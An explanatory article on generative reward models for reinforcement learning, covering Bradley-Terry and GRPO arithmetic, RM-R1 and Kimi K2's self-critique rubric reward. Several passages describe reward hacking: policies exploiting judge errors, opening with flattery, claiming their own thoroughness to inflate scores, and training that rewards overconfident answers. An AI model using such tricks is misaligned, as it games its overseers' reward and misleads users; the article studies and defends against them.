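# Generative reward models that write their own judging criteria for reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks

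## How a language model can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number that rates it, and then changes so that highly rated outputs become more likely. The number is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. For a language model, the output is an answer to a prompt. A generative reward model is a language model that reads the prompt and the policy's answer, writes an assessment, and ends with a score or verdict from which the training program takes the reward. Some of these models also write new judging criteria for each prompt. Developers use them for essays, advice, research reports and other tasks where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

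### Tasks without a checkable answer

Rewards are easy to assign in mathematics and code, where a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it can work with little data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe whose verifiable-reward stage used about 10,000 prompts, compared with roughly a million preference pairs in the stage before it.

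Kimi's page on its Kimi K2 model gives mathematics and competition coding as typical checkable tasks, and writing a research report as one that most people regard as uncheckable. A program can check that a letter of condolence stays under 200 words, but not that it is kind. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, says a research report has to cover the question, draw on reliable sources, keep its facts consistent and present the findings in a clear order. Two good reports may do all this with hardly a sentence in common, so comparing a report with a reference answer doesn't show how good it is. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standards also change with the request. Paying experts to write reference answers would therefore solve only part of the problem, because someone would still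 have to decide which departures from the reference matter.

That leaves two ways to supply a reward. A developer can train a model on human preferences to score answers directly, or have a language model reason about each answer in writing and extract a score from that text.

### The scalar reward model

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs only a number. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top that converts the model's internal state at the last token into this score. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer people preferred.

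To learn from such pairs the model needs a rule that links scores to preferences. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 > y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. Suppose the model scores one answer 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made. If they did prefer the higher-scoring answer, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap a little. If they preferred the other one, the loss is 1.17 and training pushes the two scores towards each other, and past each other if the same evidence keeps coming.

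The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 0.69, so a score of 1.2 is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

To train InstructGPT, which set the pattern for this kind of training, OpenAI built a reward model from comparisons on 33,000 prompts and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Scoring a response takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the reward model. However, the model's standards for quality are stored in its parameters, so nobody can read them or correct a single mistaken one.

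### The generative judge

A generative judge puts text between the answer and the score. The chain runs from the prompt and answers to a set of criteria, from the criteria to a critique, and from the critique to a score. Liu and colleagues, who built DeepSeek-GRM (a judge trained to write principles and critiques), write it like this:

$$\{p_i\} \sim p_\theta(x, y_1, \dots, y_n), \qquad C \sim r_\theta(x, y_1, \dots, y_n, \{p_i\}), \qquad (S_1, \dots, S_n) = f_{\text{extract}}(C)$$

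Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the answers, the $p_i$ are the criteria (DeepSeek calls them "principles"), and $C$ is the critique. The function $f_{\text{extract}}$ extracts the scores from the critique, which are whole numbers from 1 to 10 by default. The $\sim$ sign means that the model samples its text. A second run on the same answer may therefore produce different criteria and a different score, whereas a scalar model would return the same score every time.

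A set of criteria is a rubric, and the criteria often carry weights. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, ask that each criterion be explicit and that a judge be able to check it independently of the others. If the judge gives criterion $j$ a mark $c_j$ between 0 and 1, and the criterion has weight $w_j$, the score of the whole answer is

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

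The letter of condolence from the earlier example could be judged on three criteria: it names the loss plainly (weight 3), it offers specific help (weight 2), and it is short (weight 1). A long letter that is frank about the death but vague about help might get marks of 1, 0.5 and 0, for a weighted average of 0.67. If brevity had weight 3 and frankness weight 1, the same marks would give 0.33. Whoever writes the rubric can therefore halve the reward by changing only the weights.

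Many judges read the whole rubric and give one overall score without combining separate scores for each criterion. This saves effort but hides how much each criterion contributed, as *The Rules of the Game* observes. In a hybrid approach that Liu and colleagues call semi-scalar, the model writes a critique and then outputs a number through an extra layer, as a scalar model does.

Judges can also be pointwise or pairwise, whether or not they write. A pointwise judge gives each answer its own score. A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers, so it cannot score a single answer on its own. The Bradley-Terry model is easy to mistake for a pairwise judge because it learns from pairs, but after training it scores each answer separately.

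### From scores to a training step

Most of the systems that use such judges train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or something close to it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the method for mathematics. Older methods trained a separate value model to estimate what reward to expect for a prompt. GRPO dispenses with it: the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ is

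$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Say the policy writes four answers and the judge scores them 8, 6, 6 and 4. The mean is 6, so the answers lie 2, 0, 0 and −2 away from it. The squared distances average 2, which makes the standard deviation 1.41, and dividing by it gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (This divides the sum of squares by the group size, as the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by one less than the group size would give 1.22 in place of 1.41, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things on which the estimate depends.)

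The update then makes every token of the best answer somewhat more likely and every token of the worst somewhat less likely, while the two middle answers contribute nothing. For each token of answer $i$ the policy maximizes

$$\min\left[\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by the probability it had when the policy wrote the answer. The clipping limits the size of a step. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a good answer earns nothing more once the update has raised a token's probability by a fifth. The objective also subtracts a penalty for Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question and gave the penalty a weight of 0.04.

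Because of the division by the standard deviation, scores of 7, 6, 6 and 5 produce exactly the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4, so the judge does not have to measure how much better the best answer is in absolute terms. If all four answers get a 7, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Such ties can easily happen when the judge has only ten possible scores.

An error in one score also changes the advantages of the other answers. Suppose the weakest answer opens by announcing how thorough it is, and the judge therefore gives it a 9 instead of the 4 it deserved. The scores are now 8, 6, 6 and 9, and the advantages are 0.58, −0.96, −0.96 and 1.35. The update reinforces the weakest answer most and makes two ordinary answers less likely, even though the judge scored those two correctly.

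A pairwise judge produces no such scores, so the developer has to construct them. One way is to compare every answer with every other and count the wins. If one answer beats the other three, one loses to all of them and the two in the middle tie, the counts are 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which again give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Four answers need six comparisons, but 64 answers would need 2,016. To avoid making so many, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare each answer with a single reference answer from the same policy in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They run each comparison in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first.

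### Three meanings of "self-generated"

People describe the criteria or the rewards in these systems as self-generated, and the word covers at least three arrangements with different weak spots.

In DeepSeek-GRM, the same model writes the principles and judges answers by them. It sees the answers before it writes the principles, so the principles can fit the particular case. But nothing in this design prevents the model from favouring one answer early and then writing principles that support it.

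Rubric-ARM, by Xu and colleagues, uses two trained models. One writes the rubric from the prompt alone. The other receives the prompt, the two answers and the rubric, and gives the verdict. Because the first model never receives the answers, it can't write the rubric to favour one of them, but it may also miss the point on which they differ.

Kimi K2 ranks its own answers and recalibrates on tasks with checkable results. The developer's staff write the main rubrics, and the model judges its own work against them. Outsiders could in principle read these rubrics and object to them before training starts. The concern is instead with the grading, since a model that likes a certain kind of phrase when it writes may well like the same phrase when it judges.

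### Earlier work, and scores that rise while quality falls

Most of the parts existed before 2025. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI method used a handwritten list of principles to guide language models in producing safer training data. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues established the practice now called LLM-as-a-judge, in which a language model grades the answers of others using suitable instructions and no special training. Chen and colleagues place both in a period when criteria were used mainly for evaluation, which fits LLM-as-a-judge better than Constitutional AI. The first trained generative reward models followed in 2024, including those of Ankner and colleagues and of Mahan and colleagues, who trained models to write critiques as part of the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already shown the main danger, which is that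 a policy's score can keep rising after its quality has begun to fall.

A policy can raise its score by exploiting the judge's errors without getting better, which is usually called reward hacking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the true reward must fall as the measured reward rises. Observing either requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and that many human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

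The gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the runs. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance the formula returns the policy to the quality it started with, all the gains gone. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score. A KL penalty did not help in the way one might expect: it acted much like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

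The main experiment used no human judgments, so the curve shows how one reward model departs from another. The pattern seems to extend beyond this set-up, since *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites a similar rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a reward model. All the reward models in these experiments were scalar, so the results don't show whether a judge that writes out its criteria would delay the fall.

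A judge that writes its own criteria may provide a better reward than a scalar reward model, because people can read the criteria and the critique and notice when they go wrong. But GRPO uses only the score to train the policy, so sensible criteria don't help if the scores don't follow them. A judge may also pick the better answer in most test pairs for reasons that no longer hold once a policy has learned to write for that judge. Its static accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with the labels on a fixed set of answers, can't rule this out, since a policy in training keeps producing answers unlike those in the set. Evaluating such a judge therefore means checking both whether its criteria are sound and whether it trains a better policy than a scalar reward model would.

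## RM-R1: judging treated as a reasoning task

By early 2025, language models had become much better at mathematics through training that let them reason at length and rewarded correct final answers. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to judging. RM-R1 is a family of pairwise judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each reads a prompt and two answers, reasons in writing, then names the better answer.

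### Criteria for chat, a worked solution for mathematics

The judge follows a procedure called chain-of-rubrics, which starts by classifying the prompt as "reasoning" or "chat". Reasoning covers mathematics, code and questions that need specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat covers open conversation, rewriting, safety questions and general requests for help.

For a chat prompt, the judge writes criteria suited to the request, gives each a percentage weight and justifies its choices. It then compares the two answers on these criteria, quoting or paraphrasing the answers, and gives a verdict. For a reasoning prompt, it solves the problem itself and checks both answers against its solution. It writes no criteria for these prompts because correctness nearly always matters most.

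Chen and colleagues print a chat example in which a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven, including jaundice, swollen hands and feet, vision loss and painful skin lesions. Answer B explains the disease, describes seven symptoms in a sentence or two each, and recommends seeing a doctor. RM-R1 weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%, on the grounds that medical information has to be correct. It judges that skin lesions and vision loss are not typical of the disease and picks B, the answer labeled as better. A version trained without examples from stronger models gives relevance 40%, has no criterion for accuracy, and picks A, citing the range of its list.

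RM-R1 put accuracy first, and its criteria are clearly the better ones here, but its critique is less accurate than it looks. Vision loss is a recognized complication of sickle-cell disease, and swollen hands and feet, which only A mentions, are among the best-known early signs. RM-R1 also did not object to B's doubtful item, dark patches on the hands and feet.

The percentages aren't used in any calculation either. The judge writes "40%" and then picks an answer, and the training program reads only the final letter. RM-R1 also shares a weakness with DeepSeek-GRM, which is that it sees both answers before it writes its criteria.

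Suppose a mathematics prompt asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, leaving out the multiples of 3. The judge classes this as reasoning and solves it by subtracting the sum of the multiples, 1,683, from the full sum, 5,050, to get 3,367. Answer A gives 3,367 in two lines. Answer B is neatly laid out under headings, but its list of multiples stops at 96, so it subtracts only 1,584 and gets 3,466. The judge picks A, and B's layout hardly matters. If the judge had also stopped at 96, it would have picked B with equal confidence, so its verdicts on such prompts can't be much better than its own mathematics.

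### Training the judge

Chen and colleagues trained on about 72,000 labeled pairs of answers, roughly 66% of them from sources they class as reasoning. They first removed around 30% of one public data set because its rejected answers, unlike its accepted ones, consistently contained a stray formatting marker. A judge could have learned to get those pairs right from the marker alone.

The first stage was distillation, in which the judge learns to reproduce text written by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a reasoning trace and a verdict for each of about 8,700 pairs. Around a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, mostly on the harder chat prompts. For those pairs, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the prompt, the faulty trace and the correct verdict, and had it write a corrected trace. o3 therefore already knew the verdict when it wrote many of the training examples for hard chat prompts,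 where good criteria should matter most. Training on these examples may have partly taught the judge to defend a verdict instead of reaching one.

The second stage used GRPO to train the judge as the policy on the remaining 64,000 pairs. The judge wrote seven judgments for each pair and received +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. If five of the seven are correct, the mean reward is 0.43, and the advantages are 0.63 for the correct judgments and −1.58 for the wrong ones. The reward depends only on the verdict, so poor criteria followed by the right verdict earn as much as sensible ones. Since there are only two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time.

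Chen and colleagues argue that a judge trained only by distillation, which means imitating good examples, is left with superficial habits that reinforcement learning can correct. They support this with a short proof. Suppose a shortcut gives the right verdict almost always in the selected examples but fails more often elsewhere. Imitation then puts little pressure on the judge to drop the shortcut, while reinforcement learning on the wider range of cases puts more. The proof assumes this difference between the two sets of cases, without measurements from RM-R1's data. The training curves are more direct evidence for combining the stages. Without distillation, the reward dropped sharply near the end of training, and with it, the reward rose steadily.

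RM-R1 also has a second version, built on models that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 examples from its long-reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These judges skipped the first stage and went straight to GRPO. The prompt printed for them in the paper calls for an impartial evaluation and a verdict, but doesn't mention task classes or rubrics. This version had the best average score in the paper, even though it wasn't told to write criteria.

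### Where the gains came from

Three benchmarks measured the models' accuracy on fixed test sets. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small errors and avoid favoring attractive formatting, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of everyday request. The best RM-R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5, compared with 78.8 for the best scalar model listed, INF-ORM, which has 70 billion parameters.

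All of that lead comes from RM-Bench, where RM-R1 scored 83.9 and INF-ORM, a scalar model, scored 70.9. INF-ORM was slightly ahead on RMB (70.5 to 69.8) and well ahead on RewardBench, where it scored 95.1 and no RM-R1 model scored above 91.4. Mathematics and code account for five-sixths of the RM-Bench gap. RM-R1 scored 91.8 in mathematics and 74.1 in code, against 65.6 and 56.8 for INF-ORM. It also led by about 8 points on chat, and the two were nearly level on safety.

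Even this lead is uncertain, because *Skill-RM* (2026) lists INF-ORM at 75.4 on RM-Bench. With that figure, RM-R1's advantage in the overall average would shrink from 2.7 points to 1.2.

On RM-Bench, though, RM-R1 was less swayed by presentation than INF-ORM, a strength that matters for training a policy. The benchmark's hard comparisons pair a plain correct answer with a worse one that is presented more elaborately. INF-ORM's accuracy fell from 91.8 on the easy comparisons to 44.8 on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing, while RM-R1's fell only from 89.5 to 76.7.

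To find out which parts of the method helped, Chen and colleagues started from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a general model with 32 billion parameters, and added the parts one at a time. They scored each version on RewardBench.

| Version | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| + reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
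| + instructions to write a rubric | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| + task classes | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| + distillation (the full RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

RM-R1 concludes that task classes, distillation and reinforcement learning are all indispensable, but its table supports a weaker claim. Reinforcement learning added 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, and each of the other additions added 0.6 or 0.7. Rubrics added one point on hard chat prompts, equal to four or five of the 456 prompts, and nothing on reasoning.

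Reasoning accuracy rose by 2.1 points when task classes and the instruction to solve the problem first were introduced together. Solving probably contributed more than that, because the judge could already solve the problem in the earlier step, which used reinforcement learning alone. The prompt in that step asked it to compare the answers and evaluate them in its own way, and reasoning accuracy rose by 8.1 points.

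A judge can be much more accurate when it has the correct answer. When Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek tested DeepSeek-GRM on pairs of answers to checkable questions, giving it the correct answer raised its accuracy from 59.8% to 91.6%.

The main evidence for written assessment on open-ended requests is another comparison in RM-R1. The researchers trained two models on the same roughly 9,000 examples, one to output only the verdict and the other to write the full trace first. Their scores on RewardBench were almost identical (88.8 and 89.0). On RMB, which has little to do with mathematics, the model that wrote traces scored 72.0 and the other 66.9. The five-point difference could come from the criteria, the critique, or knowledge that Claude and o3 had put into the traces, and the experiment can't separate these.

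The results for the different RM-R1 models are consistent with this. The 32-billion-parameter judge instructed to write criteria beat its DeepSeek-based counterpart on RMB, 73.0 to 69.8, but lost to it by more than 11 points on RM-Bench mathematics. GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge, scored 73.8 on RMB. The smallest DeepSeek-based judge, with 7 billion parameters, scored 83.9 in mathematics, far above INF-ORM, but only 55.1 on RMB. Being able to solve problems evidently doesn't make a model good at recognizing a helpful answer.

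So most of RM-R1's lead over scalar models seems to come from solving the problem. Writing an assessment probably helps on open-ended requests too, but the instruction to write criteria added about half a point in the only experiment that isolates it.

### DeepSeek's result on long reasoning

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that long chains of reasoning do not significantly improve a general-purpose judge. They tested DeepSeek-R1 as a judge on only 300 RewardBench prompts because it was slow and expensive to run. It scored 84.9, while their own 236-billion-parameter judge, which they had fine-tuned but not put through reinforcement learning, scored 85.3.

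A gap of 0.4 points on 300 prompts amounts to about one prompt, which is too small to show that either model judges better. DeepSeek-R1 scored far higher on reasoning (95.6 against 84.3) and about a point higher on both kinds of chat, but its much lower score on safety (73.3 against 87.8) offset these leads. Liu and colleagues acknowledge its advantage on reasoning in an appendix.

DeepSeek-R1 had never been trained to judge. The DeepSeek-based RM-R1 with 32 billion parameters had been, and it scored 96.8 on reasoning and 91.1 on safety. The two sets of results are therefore easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. Long reasoning likely helps a judge on questions that need working out, but a reasoning model still has to learn what people prefer on safety questions. This is only a likely explanation, because the models differ in size and in the models they were built from.

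*Think Twice* (2025) later extended the reasoning approach with a 14-billion-parameter judge that reasons in two turns and averages 84.2 on the same three benchmarks. The judge's RewardBench score of 92.1 is still below INF-ORM's.

### Scalar and generative judges on newer benchmarks

These comparisons date from 2025, and the benchmarks have changed since. Stanford AIMS Lab's entries in a database of AI tests list the original *RewardBench* as saturated and its successor, *RewardBench 2*, as not yet saturated.

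In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by having judges pick the one correct answer from four in most sections, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Models that led the old benchmark scored at least 20 points lower on the new one. A section on ties instead uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the judge doesn't strongly prefer one of them.

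*Skill-RM* compares judges on this benchmark, on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult tasks with objectively correct verdicts:

| Judge | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| INF-ORM (70B) | scalar | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-based (32B) | generative | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| RRM (32B) | generative | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
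| RationaleRM (30B) | generative | not given | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | generative | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |

RM-R1 scores lower on RewardBench 2 than the scalar model it had beaten on average a year earlier. RM-R1's whole lead had come from RM-Bench, where a newer scalar model with a quarter of its parameters now also beats it. On JudgeBench, RM-R1 scores below GPT-4o. This can't be a general defect of reasoning judges, because RRM scores 20 points higher than RM-R1 at the same size and RationaleRM scores slightly higher than Skywork.

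One possible cause is position bias, the tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first or last. *RLBFF* (2025) suggests that another generative judge, which does well on RM-Bench and poorly on JudgeBench, may have this bias. A model that scores each answer separately can't have it.

The Skywork model uses the plain Bradley-Terry method, and its strength seems to come from its data. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* describes a training set of 26 million preference pairs, about 360 times as many as RM-R1 had. People verified some of the labels, and language models used these as a guide for selecting and labeling the rest. In preparing the data, the language models had in effect already done part of the work that RM-R1 does for every new answer. The table therefore doesn't show that a scalar model would outperform RM-R1 with equal data.

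The best generative judges are not far behind. Malik and colleagues list LMUnit, with 72 billion parameters, at 82.1 on RewardBench 2, two points below Skywork. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 without special training as a judge. It beat Skywork in mathematics (89.8 to 77.6) but trailed it at spotting answers that stray from the question (80.5 to 98.4). RM-R1 and DeepSeek-R1 show much the same split. Google has since released stronger models, and these scores don't show how well those models would judge.

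Scalar models are also much faster. *RLBFF* reports under 0.1 seconds per task for its scalar models and over 10 seconds for generative ones. The *RLBFF* scalar model reads an answer and a user-supplied criterion, then outputs one number. It scored 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench, so a judge can apply a readable criterion without writing a critique if someone else supplies the criterion. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) tries to combine scalar and generative judging in one system.

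Malik and colleagues tested in two ways how much these scores should matter to a developer who wants to train a policy. They first had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers, and the quality of the picks correlated strongly with the benchmark scores (0.87). They then trained policies with 17 scalar reward models, and here the scores were much less useful. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring ones hardly improved the policy because they had been built from a different base model than the policy.

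Chen and colleagues do not report training a policy with RM-R1 as the judge, in either the main text or the appendices. They discuss how slow the judge would be in training, and suggest letting the policy write its next batch of answers while the judge is still scoring the previous one. "Judges in creative writing: the more accurate judge often trains the weaker policy" covers whether policies trained with reasoning judges are any better.

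## Kimi K2: a model that ranks its own answers and recalibrates on checkable tasks

RM-R1's developers tested their judge only on fixed sets of answers, whereas Moonshot AI used a generative judge to train a policy, Kimi K2, which served as its own judge. K2 is a July 2025 model with 1.04 trillion parameters, and it uses 32 billion of them for each token. Much of its reinforcement learning relied on outside checks, such as known answers in mathematics and unit tests for code. For creative writing and open-ended questions, Moonshot added a "self-critique rubric reward", in which K2 ranks several of its own answers against written rubrics and learns from the ranking. Moonshot also keeps retraining K2 as a judge on results from the checkable tasks, and expects this to improve its judgment of open-ended answers as well.

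### How the loop runs

The team calls K2 the actor when it writes answers and the critic when it judges them. The critic's training starts before reinforcement learning, during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to reproduce example outputs. The team added public and in-house preference data at this stage so that K2 could judge competently by the time reinforcement learning began.

The actor then writes $K$ answers to a general prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs against the rubrics. Kimi doesn't state how the ranking becomes a reward for each answer, but counting wins would be one way. Given a reward $r(x, y_i)$ for each answer, the policy update minimizes

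$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $\bar r(x)$ is the mean reward of the $K$ answers, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated them, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being updated, and $\tau$ is a positive constant. The squared term for an answer is zero when the update multiplies that answer's probability by $e^{(r - \bar r)/\tau}$.

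Suppose the reward is the share of comparisons an answer wins, and four answers earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, for a mean of 0.5. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the training target is to make the best answer 2.7 times as likely and the worst 0.37 times as likely, and to leave the middle two unchanged. With $\tau$ at 1, the factors for the best and worst are 1.65 and 0.61, so a larger $\tau$ keeps the policy closer to the old one. The team doesn't report the value of $\tau$ it used.

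These factors come from a standard result. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\tau$ times its KL divergence from the old policy multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The exact rescaling would require a sum over every possible answer, so the objective uses the group's mean reward instead.

Unlike GRPO, this objective doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the size of the gaps between them matters. A strict ranking fixes those gaps in advance. Four answers ranked without ties get win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, however much they differ in quality. If all four are equally good, a critic that has to rank them will still push the policy towards whatever trivial feature decided the ranking.

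The team also retrains the critic while the policy is learning. For example, if the policy writes four solutions to a geometry problem and two are correct, each correct solution should beat each wrong one, which gives four comparisons with a known winner. The team doesn't describe the critic's training examples in this much detail, but it selects mathematics and logic problems of moderate difficulty for reinforcement learning, and such problems often produce a mix of right and wrong answers. Because the answers come from the current policy, the critic trains on the kinds of answers the policy now writes, along with whether they were correct.

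The team uses "verifiable" loosely, though. Its tasks with verifiable rewards also include instruction-following tasks that a language model helps grade, tasks in which a trained judge model checks for unsupported claims, and safety tests in which a judge model decides whether an attack succeeded. The team doesn't specify which of these tasks are used to retrain the critic. If all of them are, the critic learns partly from other models' grades.

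### People wrote the rubrics, and K2 weighs them

People wrote the rubrics for K2's "self-critique rubric reward", despite its name, whereas DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles. Moonshot wrote a set of core rubrics for the values it wants in an assistant and a set of prescriptive rubrics against reward hacking, and its data team wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes criteria written by people, like these, from those written by another model or by the reward model itself.

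The same technical report also describes rubrics for synthetic tool-use tasks, which may add to the confusion. There the team generated each task together with a rubric of success criteria, and a language model used the rubric to decide which attempts to keep as training data. Those rubrics are separate from the ones that the critic uses to rank open-ended answers:

| Rubric | Kind | What it asks for |
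|---|---|---|
| Clarity and relevance | core | A succinct answer that fully meets the request, with one definite answer where the user expects a choice |
| Conversational fluency and engagement | core | A natural dialogue with relevant observations, a fitting tone and follow-up questions only where useful |
| Objective and grounded interaction | core | Attention to the substance of the request, without flattery or remarks about the question itself |
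| Initial praise | prescriptive | No compliment to the user or the question at the start |
| Explicit justification | prescriptive | No sentence or clause about why the answer is good or how it met the request |

The wording of each prescriptive rubric makes it fairly clear which trick it is meant to stop, though Kimi doesn't state this. The rubric on initial praise targets flattery. "That's a beautiful question" is easy to produce and fits any prompt, so if the critic favors it even slightly, the policy can gain a small reward on every prompt. The rubric on explicit justification targets claims about the answer's own quality. A weak essay could end with a claim that it has covered every important aspect of the topic, and a critic that accepts the claim would rank the essay too high.

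The team also guarded against the second trick in its instruction-following tasks, with a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Both prescriptive rubrics are narrow. The first allows a compliment in the second sentence, which only the broader core rubric against flattery would catch. "Policies that exploit rubric judges" covers experiments on how policies find such gaps.

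K2 ranks answers by weighing the rubrics against what the report calls its "internal priors". The team can mark some rubrics as mandatory, but the rubrics alone still don't determine the ranking, and they have no numerical weights.

The core rubrics can conflict. Suppose a user asks which of two trains to take to a meeting. One answer just recommends the faster train. The other recommends it too, but also mentions that the slower train has tables and asks whether the user needs to work on the way. The clarity rubric favors the first answer and the fluency rubric favors the second, so K2's own preference decides. Someone who has read all five rubrics may therefore still not know which answer K2 will reward.

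### An admitted preference for confident answers

The Kimi team warns that this reward may favor answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. It attributes this risk to rules that penalize disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and to rubrics that reward a single decisive answer when a user asks for a recommendation. K2 may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty.

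The second cause is evident in the clarity rubric, but the first doesn't match the printed rules: the team attributes the ban on hedging to the prescriptive rubrics, and neither of the two it lists mentions hedging. Either the list is incomplete or the team expects the critic to read the ban on self-justification more broadly than it is worded.

Suppose a runner with knee pain asks whether to stop training. One answer tells them to rest for two weeks. Another explains that the right advice depends on where the pain is, and lists the signs that call for a doctor. The second answer is more responsible, but a critic that applies the clarity rubric strictly would rank the first higher. If that happens on thousands of prompts, the policy learns to give confident-sounding answers.

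Retraining the critic on checkable tasks probably doesn't correct this bias and could make it worse. A program that grades mathematics answers checks only the final result, so "probably 12" counts the same as "12", and "there isn't enough information" counts as wrong. Unless the tasks include unanswerable questions, the critic gets no training examples in which caution was the better response.

The judge that penalizes claims unsupported by the context works in the other direction. K2 does well on tests for such claims, with a hallucination rate of 1.1% on a summarization benchmark and 7.4% on one where the model answers from supplied documents. But both tests provide a text to keep to, so they don't measure whether K2 admits doubt when it has to rely on its own knowledge.

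That situation is common. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, K2 answered 31.0% correctly, better than most of the models it was compared with but below GPT-4.1's 42.3%. On the rest, it either gave a wrong answer or declined to give one. A user would need to know which, but may not be able to tell if the policy was trained to sound decisive.

### Whether accuracy on checkable tasks improves judgments of taste

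K2's design relies mainly on the claim that calibrating a critic on checkable tasks also makes it better at judging subjective ones. On its page about the model, Kimi describes this as using verifiable rewards to estimate non-verifiable ones more accurately. If it works, developers could improve a judge of essays or advice without collecting many new human preferences.

Some carry-over seems likely because many open-ended answers contain parts that are right or wrong, such as the arithmetic in a household budget or the dates in a travel plan. A critic that gets better at finding errors should judge those answers better, even if its judgment of prose style stays the same.

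Fresh data may matter more. Gao and colleagues kept their reward models fixed while the policies moved further from the answers those models were trained on. K2's critic keeps receiving answers from the latest policy, some with known outcomes. Suppose the policy starts ending faulty derivations with polished summaries. On mathematics prompts, checking against the known answer reveals that the result is wrong. The critic can then learn to discount polished summaries, perhaps also in essays, which have no reference answer.

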